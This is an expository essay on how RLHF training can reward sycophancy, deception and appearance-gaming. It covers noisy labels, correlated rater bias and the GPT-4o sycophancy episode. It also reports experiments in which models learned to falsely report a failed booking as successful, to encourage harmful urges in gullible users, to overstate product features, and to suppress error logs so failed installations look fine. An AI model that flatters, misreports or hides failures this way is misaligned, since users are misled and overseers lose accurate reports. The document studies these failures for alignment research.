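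Most of the models changed their choice under open pressure. Wu correctly reminded them what they had chosen, but said the other answer was much better and asked them to reconsider. Among the thirteen models that took this test in its intended form, the median model changed its choice in 91% of trials. Nobody normally argues with an AI judge while it works, so this figure isn't an error rate either.

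### What wrong labels do to a reward model

To test how much unstable labels could matter, Wu trained reward models on a public set of about 160,000 comparisons from Anthropic and flipped some of the labels at random. Wu measured the reward signal by the average gap between the scores of the answers people chose and those they rejected. Flipping about 16% of the labels halved this gap in a small model, while halving it in a model 23 times larger took about 33%. Developers usually check a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it scores the chosen answer higher. In the small model, pairwise accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped and by 4.5 points with 30%.

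The Bradley–Terry formula shows how noisy labels can shrink the gap between two answers' scores without changing pairwise accuracy. If 90 out of 100 raters prefer A to B, the fitted gap is 2.2. If a fifth of the labels are then flipped at random, A keeps 72 of its 90 votes and gains 2 of B's 10, for a total of 74. The gap falls by about half, to 1.05, but A still scores higher, so pairwise accuracy does not change.

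A halved gap is therefore less serious than a changed order. Halving every reward leaves all policies in the same order, although a learner penalized for straying from its starting point will move less far. But flipping 30% of the labels also made the small model rank about 20% of test pairs in the opposite order from the version trained on the original labels.

Wu also used the small reward models to pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers, and judged the picks with a model trained on the original labels. A reward model trained with half the labels flipped, which leaves no information about preferences, did no better than picking at random. Its own scores for the winning answers still rose as the number of candidates grew, because the highest of 64 scores tends to beat the highest of four even if the scores are unrelated to quality. A developer who watched only those scores would have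 seen what looked like steady improvement.

These models are small, and larger ones may tolerate more noise. But Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the labels were wrong before any were flipped. Which labels were flipped also mattered. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the closest scores nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. Raters are most likely to be unsure about close pairs, so their real mistakes may do more damage than random flips.

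### Errors that raters share

When 1,000 raters compare two equally good answers, A and B, and make independent mistakes, the share who pick A is typically within 1.6 percentage points of 50%. With a million raters, it is typically within 0.05 points. The mistakes cancel because a mistake in favor of A is as likely as one in favor of B.

This cancelling fails when something pushes many ratings the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider raters whose work has left them strained or distressed, and who may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. Suppose that a fifth of all ratings come from people in this state, and that it makes them 15 points more likely to pick the warmer of two equally good answers. The share who pick the warmer answer is then

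$$0.50 + 0.20\times 0.15 = 0.53.$$

Collecting more ratings under the same conditions only makes the 53% estimate more precise. The reward model learns to add about 0.12 to the score for warmth. Checking whether raters agree may not expose the problem, since people in the same state tend to make the same mistake.

Raters who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of upsetting material may also make correlated mistakes, which make their average rating less reliable. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their ratings are only as informative as those of about 48 independent people. Separately, if the same pressure acts on many raters, their average can be wrong even when each of them decides independently.

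Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis, and their numbers are only illustrative. Most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate violent and abusive content, with little from people who compare chatbot answers. One proposed test, which only the companies that hold the rating records could run, would check whether raters increasingly prefer comforting answers as they see more distressing material.

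### How training amplifies agreement

Training can turn a slight preference among raters, such as 53%, into a strong habit in the learner. The best-studied case is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated or implied belief even when it is wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training has this effect.

RLHF's trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the starting model has an exact solution. It multiplies the original probability of every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ by a weight that grows exponentially with the answer's reward:

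$$\pi_k(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\;e^{k\,r(x,y)}}{Z}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model, $r$ is the learned reward, and $Z$ rescales the results so they add up to 1. The number $k$ is the strength of the optimisation, and a weaker penalty means a larger $k$.

Now take a prompt in which the user is mistaken, and sort the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers that agree. Let $m_1$ be the average weight $e^{kr}$ among the agreeing answers, and $m_0$ the average among the correcting ones. Training then changes the share of agreeing answers by

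$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}.$$

Everything in this expression except $m_1-m_0$ is positive or zero. Agreement with the mistake therefore increases exactly when agreeing answers have the larger average weight. If the starting model never agrees with the mistake, $p$ is zero and training cannot increase it.

When $k$ is small, $e^{kr}$ is close to $1+kr$, so comparing average weights amounts to comparing average rewards. This gives the mean-gap condition, under which gentle optimisation increases agreement if

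$$\mathbb{E}[\,r\mid \text{agrees}\,]\;>\;\mathbb{E}[\,r\mid \text{corrects}\,].$$

For example, a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks for a fact about the capital. The starting model goes along with the mistake 20% of the time. The reward model gives every agreeing answer 1.5 and every correcting answer 1.0, a gap of 0.5. Stronger optimisation makes the learner agree more and more often:

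| Optimisation strength $k$ | Weight of an agreeing answer relative to a correcting one | Answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 1.0 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 29% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 4 | 7.4 | 65% |

The raters behind this reward model need not be especially gullible. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model learns a gap of 0.5 if raters pick the agreeing answer 62% of the time. Even the strained raters' gap of 0.12 would more than triple the odds of a warm answer at $k=10$.

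Averages can mislead under strong optimisation, because exponential weighting amplifies the highest scores most. Suppose that correcting answers all score 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0.5 and the tenth is unusually charming and scores 3. Agreeing answers then average only 0.75. With $k=0.5$, the share of answers that agree falls slightly, from 20% to 19.6%. With $k=2$, it rises to 59%, nearly all of it from the charming answers. A developer who saw sycophancy fall under gentle optimisation therefore could not assume that it would keep falling under stronger optimisation.

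Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong belief to each, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy, and picking from more answers increased it further. On the remaining prompts, which were the majority, the same procedure made the model more truthful, so the effect of optimisation depended on which answers the reward model favoured.

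The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a mistaken user. The smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above its starting level is

$$\lambda=\max\Big(0,\;\frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big).$$

In the Sydney example the penalty is 0.5, which cancels the gap and returns agreement to 20% at every strength. With the charming answers and $k=2$, it is about 0.88. Shapira and colleagues proved that this correction changes the trained model as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. A developer would also need a detector for both the user's mistake and the learner's agreement with it. Agreement can be implicit, such as when an answer leaves something out, and a learner trained against an imperfect detector may find the kinds of agreement that the detector misses. The penalty also does not remove the 20% agreement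 that was there at the start.

### Do models learn to persuade their raters?

A sycophantic learner agrees with what a user already believes. Training might also teach a learner to make people believe false things. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages, mostly stories, and to argue for its answers, and they trained another to write programs. People then judged output from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes for each answer about a passage, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

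After RLHF, the judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, although the answers were barely more correct. For questions about passages, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 47% to 70% with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes, and from 41% to 65% with one built for the task. For programs, the share rose from 30% to 48%, even though the student judges spent slightly longer on each one. When answering questions about passages, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. When programming, it wrote code that was harder to read but still passed the few simple tests the students tried.

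Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on this work and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The trained model gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of the questions. The training code had cut each story to a short opening section, which in about 86% to 88% of cases was not enough to settle the question. The reward model that scored the answers was not given the story at all. The model could therefore learn only to sound convincing, because it lacked the information to find the right answer and the reward model could not reward it for being right.

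Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer learner that could fit them, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original set-up it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. To separate the causes, they kept the new learner but cut the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full stories accounted for most of the gain. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which means the change of learner or prompting also contributed.

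The first author of the original study told Chandna, Fluri and Carroll that the study deliberately withheld the whole story from the judge, because human judges in an earlier experiment had not seen it either. They reply that those human judges had other aids for checking an argument, and that the original paper never mentions the choice. They also found that the study's code cut off about a third of the programming problems.

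The re-examination covered only one of the three set-ups, the story questions with the reward model built from Arena votes, and did not repeat the human study. The finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models therefore stands, but the re-examination undermines the claim that an ordinary training process produced those models. More than a quarter of the repaired model's answers are still wrong, and nobody has measured whether those answers are unusually convincing.

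### Feedback from users and from paid annotators

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people, and that this has happened in real products. They point out that the feedback in those cases came from users, and that feedback from paid annotators differs in important ways.

Annotators follow written guidelines and usually compare answers to somebody else's question, while users react to answers to their own questions, often with a single click. Users know better than annotators why they asked, and annotators' priorities may differ from the public's. But users also have a stake in the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to think an answer that agrees with it is correct. They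 have not tested this. Voters on Chatbot Arena resemble both groups, since they write their own prompts but compare two answers side by side.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied how far a model might go to please users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small chat model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.

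In another scenario, users told a therapy chatbot about urges such as taking drugs or stealing, and the model learned to encourage these urges in users who rewarded it for doing so. When only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from background details suggesting they were gullible or dependent, and it behaved properly with everyone else. Such behaviour would barely affect an average over all users, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed it too. The simulated users were designed to be exploitable, so the experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour if such people exist, but not how many of them there are.

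In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how training a shopping assistant on customer satisfaction changed its claims. The assistant could see the features of three products, while the customer saw only the prices. When the cheapest product lacked the feature the customer wanted, the assistant claimed that the product had it in 12% of cases before RLHF and 68% after. When the assistant had no information about the feature, such claims rose from 21% to 85%. The share of answers that received the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions about the features suggested that it still had mostly accurate information but had become less likely to report it.

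In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models on ratings from a larger language model that played the customer. The simulated customer rated the conversation before finding out whether the purchase was any good. As training went on, satisfaction rose while the real value of the purchases fell below zero, on a scale where buying nothing counts as zero. The result shows the effect of rewarding satisfaction at that moment, provided that real shoppers would be as trusting as the simulated one.

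*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test Meta ran on real users. Users of Meta's assistant can attach a heart emoji to an answer, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts and added it to the usual rewards for helpfulness and safety, which came from trained annotators. In a live trial with at least a million prompts per version, giving predicted hearts a small weight increased the hearts users gave by 9.7%, and a larger weight increased them by 28%.

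The assistant's tone became more positive and bubbly, while its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When training pushed too hard for hearts, it began ending conversations with "Bye! Sending Love!", since people often give hearts when they say goodbye. The reward model also gave lower scores to justified refusals, which seldom get hearts from users. Yet its predictions were accurate. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, they had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. A more accurate reward model would not have helped much, because hearts are a poor measure of helpfulness and safety.

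This kind of problem reached the public on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

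OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, not a controlled experiment, so it cannot show how much of the increase in sycophancy came from the user ratings.

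Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But none of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI went ahead. Its trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped to train the model. A model that has learned to win users' immediate approval will do well in a trial that measures immediate approval, regardless of whether its advice helps them later.

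## What is learned when the rater sees less than the learner?

People who used the flattering version of GPT-4o could read the answers they were rating. But AI systems also do a lot of work that their raters don't see, such as running commands and editing files. A rater who sees only part of the work has to guess at the rest, and training then rewards the learner for whatever produces a favourable guess.

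Lang and colleagues modeled this problem mathematically. They kept all the assumptions under which comparisons reveal a rater's returns, except the assumption that the rater sees everything. In their model, the learner sees the full state of the world, while the rater sees only observations, such as a log file.

### Training for appearances

When the rater sees observations $o$, they form a belief $B(s\mid o)$, which is the probability they give to each course of behaviour $s$ that could have produced $o$. They then judge $o$ by its expected return under this belief. For example, if they think a short log is equally likely to come from a job worth 10 and a job worth 0, they treat it as worth 5.

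Standard RLHF ignores this step and treats the ratings as judgements of the behaviour itself. With unlimited comparisons, it gives each course of behaviour the following score, up to the usual constant:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim B(\cdot\mid O(s))}\big[G(s')\big].$$

Here $O(s)$ is what the rater sees when $s$ happens, and $s'$ stands for each thing the rater thinks may have happened. Reinforcement learning then maximises the policy's average score, $J_{\text{obs}}$, which measures how good its behaviour looks to the rater, when it should maximise the average return, $J$. Lang and colleagues proved this for settings where a given state always produces the same observation. They argue that it also applies to direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

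A rater who knew the learner's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would not cause this problem, because they could calculate the policy's average reward and give correct feedback without observing anything. Real raters don't know the policy, and in the model they keep interpreting observations the same way as training changes the learner.

### When silence looks better than failure

In the main example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, which lets programs run calculations on a graphics card. The rater reads the log afterwards. The assistant can stop after the drivers, or it can try to install CUDA and let the log record success or failure. It can also try to install CUDA with a command that suppresses error messages, so that a failed installation doesn't show up in the log.

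The drivers are worth 1 point. Installing CUDA successfully adds 10, and failing subtracts 5. Hiding a failure subtracts a further $r$, because the rater would mind being misled. Take $r=1$ and suppose the installation succeeds half the time.

If a log mentions only the drivers, the assistant may have stopped there, for a return of 1, or hidden a failure, for a return of −5. A rater who thinks these are equally likely values the log at −2. A log with an error message is worth −4, so hiding a failure raises the rater's estimate by 2 points.

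| What the assistant does | True average return ($J$) | Average return as it looks to the rater ($J_{\text{obs}}$) |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Logging errors is the best policy, but standard RLHF chooses to hide them.

The outcome depends on how the rater interprets silence. Let $p_H$ be the probability that the rater gives to a hidden failure. The silent log then looks worth $1-p_H(5+r)$, which is better than −4 whenever

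$$p_H<\frac{5}{5+r}.$$

With $r=1$, the threshold is 83%, so a rater who is 80% sure that silence means a hidden failure will still reward the assistant for hiding it. With $r=20$, when the rater minds hidden failures much more, a suspicion above 20% stops this. Lang and colleagues trained learners on a simulated rater's choices, varying the penalty and the suspicion, and the learners switched policy exactly at the thresholds the formula gives.

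A more suspicious rater can make the assistant learn a worse policy. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time. The best policy is then to stop after the drivers, for a return of 1, because trying to install CUDA openly averages −2.5. But a rater who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure values stopping at −4.4. Standard RLHF therefore teaches the assistant to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure looks better to the rater than silence.

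Whenever the chance of success is below one in three, standard RLHF fails to learn the right policy, however suspicious the rater is. An assistant that tries to install CUDA with errors hidden produces either a visible success or the same silent log as stopping, so on average trying always looks better to the rater than stopping.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

These two failures have names. For any course of behaviour, the overestimation error is the amount by which the rater's estimate exceeds the true return, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short:

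$$E^+(s)=\max\big(0,\,G_{\text{obs}}(s)-G(s)\big),\qquad E^-(s)=\max\big(0,\,G(s)-G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big).$$

Let $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$ denote their averages under a policy $\pi$. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to another policy if the rater overestimates it more (higher $\bar E^+$) and it looks better to the rater (higher $J_{\text{obs}}$). The definition does not require intent to deceive.

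A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower $\bar E^-$ and a lower $J$, meaning that the rater underestimates it less but it achieves less. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who has an hour a week with an advisor. The student could explain the past week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning. Explaining it for the whole hour would leave the advisor better informed but the student without a plan.

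Their Theorem 4.5 states that if each state always produces the same observation, standard RLHF can go wrong only in these two ways. If RLHF produces a policy that maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$ but is not truly optimal, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a truly optimal policy that does not maximise $J_{\text{obs}}$.

The proof relies on the fact that, for every policy,

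$$\bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^-(\pi)=J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi).$$

The policy from RLHF looks better than the optimal one but is worse, so both sides of the equation are larger for it. This requires more overestimation or less underestimation. In the first CUDA case, hiding errors raises the overestimation error from 0 to 1.5, which is deceptive inflation. In the second, trying the installation openly removes an underestimation error of 5.4 but lowers the true return by 3.5 points, which is overjustification.

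If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0 and the rater is always certain, then the overestimation error $\bar E^+$ is the share of answers that are wrong but accepted. That share rose after RLHF in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, where the judges were short of time.

The rater's errors alone don't show whether a policy is good. Lang and colleagues give examples in which RLHF finds the best policy even though the rater overestimates it, and others in which it finds a poor policy that the rater underestimates. The learner may also hide problems it didn't cause. In another of their examples, an episode sometimes begins in a bad state, and the learner gives up reward to keep the rater from finding out.

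Their other software example concerns overly long logs. An assistant has installed Python and can now install NumPy, an add-on for numerical work. By default, a successful installation adds nothing to the log, so it looks the same as not trying. A "verbose" option records the success in a long log that the rater would rather not see. Success earns 5 points, or 4 with the long log, and failure loses 1 point. If the installation succeeds half the time, the default option is best.

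Standard RLHF never chooses the default option, because not installing NumPy always looks better to the rater, producing the same silent log with no risk of a visible error. If the rater thinks there is less than a 30% chance that silence means success, RLHF chooses the long log. If the rater thinks the chance is more than 30%, RLHF chooses not to install NumPy, since the rater will give it credit for a probable success.

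Raters can't always prevent this by choosing more cleverly. Lang and colleagues constructed a case in which a rater watches a cleaning robot from the corridor. The robot can clean a room and close the door, but it sometimes gets stuck in the doorway on the way out. It can also close the door without cleaning, which never gets it stuck. RLHF teaches the robot to skip the cleaning if the rater prefers a closed door to a stuck robot, and to get stuck if the rater prefers the reverse. No pattern of choices between these two sights teaches it to clean.

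Showing raters everything would solve this problem, but Liang and colleagues point out that people may also fail to predict the later consequences of an interaction. Lang and colleagues' model leaves out this possibility.

### Does it help to know what the rater believes?

Standard RLHF makes these mistakes partly because it assumes that the rater saw everything. A corrected learner could instead infer which returns would explain the rater's choices, given what the rater saw and believed. Lang and colleagues worked out how much such a learner could infer from unlimited comparisons if it had an exact model of the rater's beliefs.

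Their Theorem 5.2 describes everything that remains uncertain. Let $\mathbf B$ be the table of the rater's beliefs, and let $\boldsymbol\Gamma$ be the operation that adds up the rewards of individual states into returns. A return function $\tilde G$ fits all the rater's choices exactly when

$$\tilde G=G+G'+c,\qquad G'\in\ker\mathbf B\cap\operatorname{im}\boldsymbol\Gamma.$$

The constant $c$ is harmless, as before. The term $G'$ is a change to the returns that comes from changing the rewards of individual states ($\operatorname{im}\boldsymbol\Gamma$) and averages to zero under the rater's belief for every possible observation ($\ker\mathbf B$). Lang and colleagues call the set of all such changes the ambiguity. If this set contains anything besides zero, no algorithm can identify the true returns without further assumptions.

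In the CUDA task, the log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant had switched error messages off. Suppose the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely. The learner can then infer from their choices only that the two kinds of success have an average value of 10. The true values are 10 and 10, but the rater would make the same choices if a success were worth 0 with error messages on and 20 with them off. A learner that settled on 0 and 20 would switch error messages off, even if it had a perfect model of the rater's beliefs.

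In the NumPy task, the ambiguity vanishes. The rater can't tell a silent success from stopping after Python, but other logs reveal what stopping is worth. Suppose that Python is worth 1 point. The learner can discover this by comparing failed attempts to install NumPy with and without Python, and it can add the point to the value of doing nothing. If a rater who is 90% sure that silence means success treats the silent log as worth 5.5, the learner can solve

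$$0.9x+0.1\times 1=5.5$$

and find that a silent success is worth 6.

A learner that wrongly assumed 80% would infer about 6.6. Lang and colleagues proved that when there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. How small those errors in belief must be depends on the task. If the rater thought there was only a 1% chance that silence meant success, and the learner assumed the rater thought 0.5%, the learner would infer a value of 11 instead of 6.

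Lang and colleagues also trained a corrected learner on the exact choice probabilities of a simulated rater, and told it exactly what the rater believed:

| Task and chance of success | Rater's belief about a silent log | Standard RLHF | Corrected learner | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% chance of a hidden failure | Installs, hides errors | Installs, hides errors | Installs, logs errors |
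| CUDA, 10% | 90% chance of a hidden failure | Installs, logs errors | Stops | Stops |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% chance of success | Stops | Installs, short log | Installs, short log |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% chance of success | Installs, long log | Installs, short log | Installs, short log |

The corrected learner found the best action in three of four cases, while standard RLHF found it in none. However, Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second CUDA case to luck, because the ambiguity remained. Their theory guarantees only the NumPy results. They also describe a case in which some returns that fit the rater's choices perfectly lead to worse behaviour than maximising appearances would.

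These tasks have only a handful of states. For anything larger, somebody would have to specify, for every possible observation, how likely each rater thinks every possible history is. People don't have such beliefs about complicated events.

### Beliefs about features

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from the beliefs people plausibly have about a few important features of what happened. One of its examples is a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but from the camera's angle it seemed to be holding it, and the raters approved. If the learner knew that the raters believed the hand was holding the ball, it could treat their approval as evidence that they value grasping.

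In this theory, each feature $i$ has a value $R_i$ to the rater. Its true strength in a course of behaviour $s$ is $\lambda_i(s)$, and the strength the rater believes it has after observing $o$ is $\epsilon_i(o)$. The true return and the rating are then

$$G(s)=\sum_i\lambda_i(s)\,R_i,\qquad G_{\text{rated}}(o)=\sum_i\epsilon_i(o)\,R_i.$$

The learner uses the believed strengths to work out the values from the ratings, then combines those values with the true strengths.

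Suppose the features are "the hand is near the ball" and "the hand is holding the ball". A rater gives 2 points to a clip in which the hand is clearly near the ball but not holding it, and 10 to the misleading clip, in which they believe both features are present. Holding the ball must therefore be worth 8 points. The learner can now give 10 points to a real grasp and only 2 to the misleading clip, while standard RLHF would give 10 to both.

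Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the ratings determine the return of every course of behaviour. They proved that a model is complete if the true feature strengths of any behaviour can be written as a weighted sum of the strengths that raters believe they observe. Roughly, raters have to notice each feature at least sometimes, and in enough different combinations to separate its value from the values of the others. This may not take much data. In one example, a child's scores for four stories are enough to work out how much she likes rule-breaking, non-linear plots, scariness and moral lessons.

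In another of their examples, a rater checks computer code and misses a security vulnerability. If the rater never notices any vulnerabilities, the ratings are consistent with any value for them, including a large reward. But suppose the rater gives plain working code 3 points and gives −7 to a similar sample in which they notice a vulnerability. The learner can infer that a vulnerability lowers a rating by 10 points, and mark down the sample in which the rater missed one. This works only if the learner finds the missed vulnerability on its own and knows that the rater overlooked it.

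### Models that need not match the rater exactly

Nobody has a full list of the features a rater cares about, so Lang and Forré also ask when a different belief model can replace the rater's true one. A belief model covers the true one if it can reproduce every combination of returns and ratings that the true one allows. If a covering model is also complete, any values in it that explain the ratings give the right returns, even if its features differ from the rater's.

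A covering model is at least as ambiguous as the true model, and a very flexible one may be much more ambiguous. Lang and Forré show this with a robot hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The rater watches from below, so they can't tell an arrangement from its mirror image, and they only care whether the hand presses while it is over the button. A model that gives every arrangement its own reward covers the rater's true model, but it is ambiguous. A bonus for pressing in one arrangement and an equal penalty for pressing in its mirror image cancel out in every rating. Requiring mirror images and rotations to have equal rewards removes the ambiguity. The model still covers the rater's, because the rater doesn't care whether the scene is rotated or mirrored.

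For realistic tasks, Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model from foundation models, the large neural networks behind systems such as chat assistants. One network would process a full record of what happened, and its internal activity would supply the features. A second would process only what the rater saw and model the rater's beliefs. The learner would use the second network to infer from the ratings how much the rater values each feature, then apply those values to the first network's features. The rater's concepts would have to be weighted sums of the networks' internal features, and Lang and Forré cite evidence that many human concepts are represented this way.

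The difficult part is making the stand-in share the rater's mistakes. If the rater only lacks information that nobody could recover from the observations, the same network can play both roles. The method is then close to ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model is given only what the rater saw while it learns from the ratings, and is given everything when it later scores the learner.

If the rater also misunderstands what they see, the stand-in has to misunderstand it too. Lang and Forré suggest prompting or fine-tuning a network to think like a typical human evaluator, or using a less capable version from earlier in its training. They acknowledge that a network may imitate a person's answers but still represent the truth internally, so that its features would not match the rater's beliefs.

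Lang and Forré did not test the proposal. They recommend trying it on simulated raters with known beliefs, where the theory makes exact predictions. The main theory also assumes that raters give exact scores. If raters make comparisons instead, the scores contain an unknown constant, which could distort the inferred returns when the theory is applied to the internal features of a real network.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) objects more broadly that modelling evaluators' beliefs, as Lang and colleagues do, depends on task-specific right answers or measurable beliefs, which limits its use in open-ended interactions. It is easy to check whether CUDA is installed, but much harder to establish what happened in a long conversation about changing careers, or what the user believed about it.

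## Must the learner share the rater's concepts?

A learner can model a rater's beliefs only if it can represent the concepts they involve. Lang and Forré's proposal assumes that a large neural network already contains these concepts. If the learner's concepts differ from the rater's, it may draw the wrong conclusion even from the rater's careful, sincere choice.

### Alice and the bakery

Rane and colleagues describe a woman called Alice who wants a cup of coffee. She would much rather go to a family bakery than to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard with buildings on every side. One of the buildings is unlocked and she could walk through it, but she doesn't know that, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who knows about the unlocked building, and assumes Alice does too, concludes that she prefers the fast-food restaurant.

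Alice's simplified picture of the city is a construal. People simplify because it saves effort, and nobody crossing a city tries every door. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that they plan with an accurate map. Rane and colleagues instead infer the construal and the reward function together:

$$P(R,\tilde T\mid \zeta)\;\propto\;P(\zeta\mid R,\tilde T)\,P(R,\tilde T).$$

Here $\zeta$ is the route the observer sees, $R$ is a candidate reward function and $\tilde T$ is a candidate construal, written as rules for where each step leads. Under the true rules, $T$, a step towards the unlocked door takes Alice inside, but under her construal it leaves her on the street. $P(\zeta\mid R,\tilde T)$ is the probability that someone who wanted what $R$ rewards and believed $\tilde T$ would take that route.

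Suppose the observer considers two preferences (bakery or fast food) and two construals (Alice knows about the door or she doesn't), and initially treats all four combinations as equally likely. Three of the four predict a trip to the fast-food restaurant; the exception is that Alice prefers the bakery and knows about the door. After one trip, the observer should put the chance that Alice prefers the bakery at one in three, while an observer who ignores construals would put it close to zero. If the bakery then opens a stall on the street and Alice buys her coffee there, the only combination that explains both trips is that she prefers the bakery and doesn't know about the door.

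Rane and colleagues tested this on simulated walkers in three small mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Blue blocks stood in the way, some with lighter blue passages through them. One walker preferred the pink goal but ignored the passages, so it could reach pink in only one maze. It went to yellow in the other two, and a learner that inferred only rewards concluded with confidence that it preferred yellow. A learner that also inferred construals concluded, correctly, that it preferred pink. When walkers knew about the passages, the two learners did about equally well.

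To show how much is at stake, Rane and colleagues also give a limit on the loss from ignoring construals. Let $V_{\text{con}}$ be the true value of the policy the learner derives when it takes the construal into account, and $V_{\text{std}}$ the value when it assumes an accurate map. Then

$$|V_{\text{con}}-V_{\text{std}}|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\big\lVert T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde T(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\rVert_1 .$$

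$R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and the last term is the person's worst mistake about where a step leads. The limit rises quickly as the person looks further ahead, but it gives little information about mistakes like Alice's. With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards of at most 1 in size, the fraction is 90. Alice is certain of the wrong outcome, which counts as a mismatch of 2, so the limit is 180. But no return in this setting can exceed 10 in size, so the returns of two policies can't differ by more than 20. The formula gives a tighter limit than this only when the mismatch is below about 0.22. Because it is an upper limit, it also doesn't show that a large loss actually occurs, for which the mazes are better evidence.

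People seem to do better than the standard learner. Rane and colleagues showed 100 participants replays of the same routes and asked which goal each walker preferred and whether the walker knew about the passages. In the difficult case, 70% identified the preference correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. Their answers correlated at 0.97 with those of the learner that inferred construals and at 0.76 with those of the one that didn't, although each correlation rests on only four cases. The instructions told participants that some walkers might not be paying attention to the passages, so the study shows that people can reason about construals after a hint, but not that they would do so unprompted.

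The learner also had help, because the researchers had decided in advance what a walker might overlook. In a real city, people can overlook almost anything, and Rane and colleagues acknowledge that a hand-written list of construals would not be enough. Letting the learner attribute any picture of the city to Alice would not work either, because some false picture would explain almost any route, whatever she wanted. This is the same problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised, with false pictures of the city in place of irrational planners.

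### Concepts with no counterpart

The observer in Alice's city has the concept of a locked building, and so can represent her mistake. The problem is harder if the learner has a different ontology, which is the set of concepts a mind uses to describe the world. For example, a system might classify plants by its own scheme, with no category that matches "tree". To say how many trees are in a garden, it would need to translate its description of the garden into a human one.

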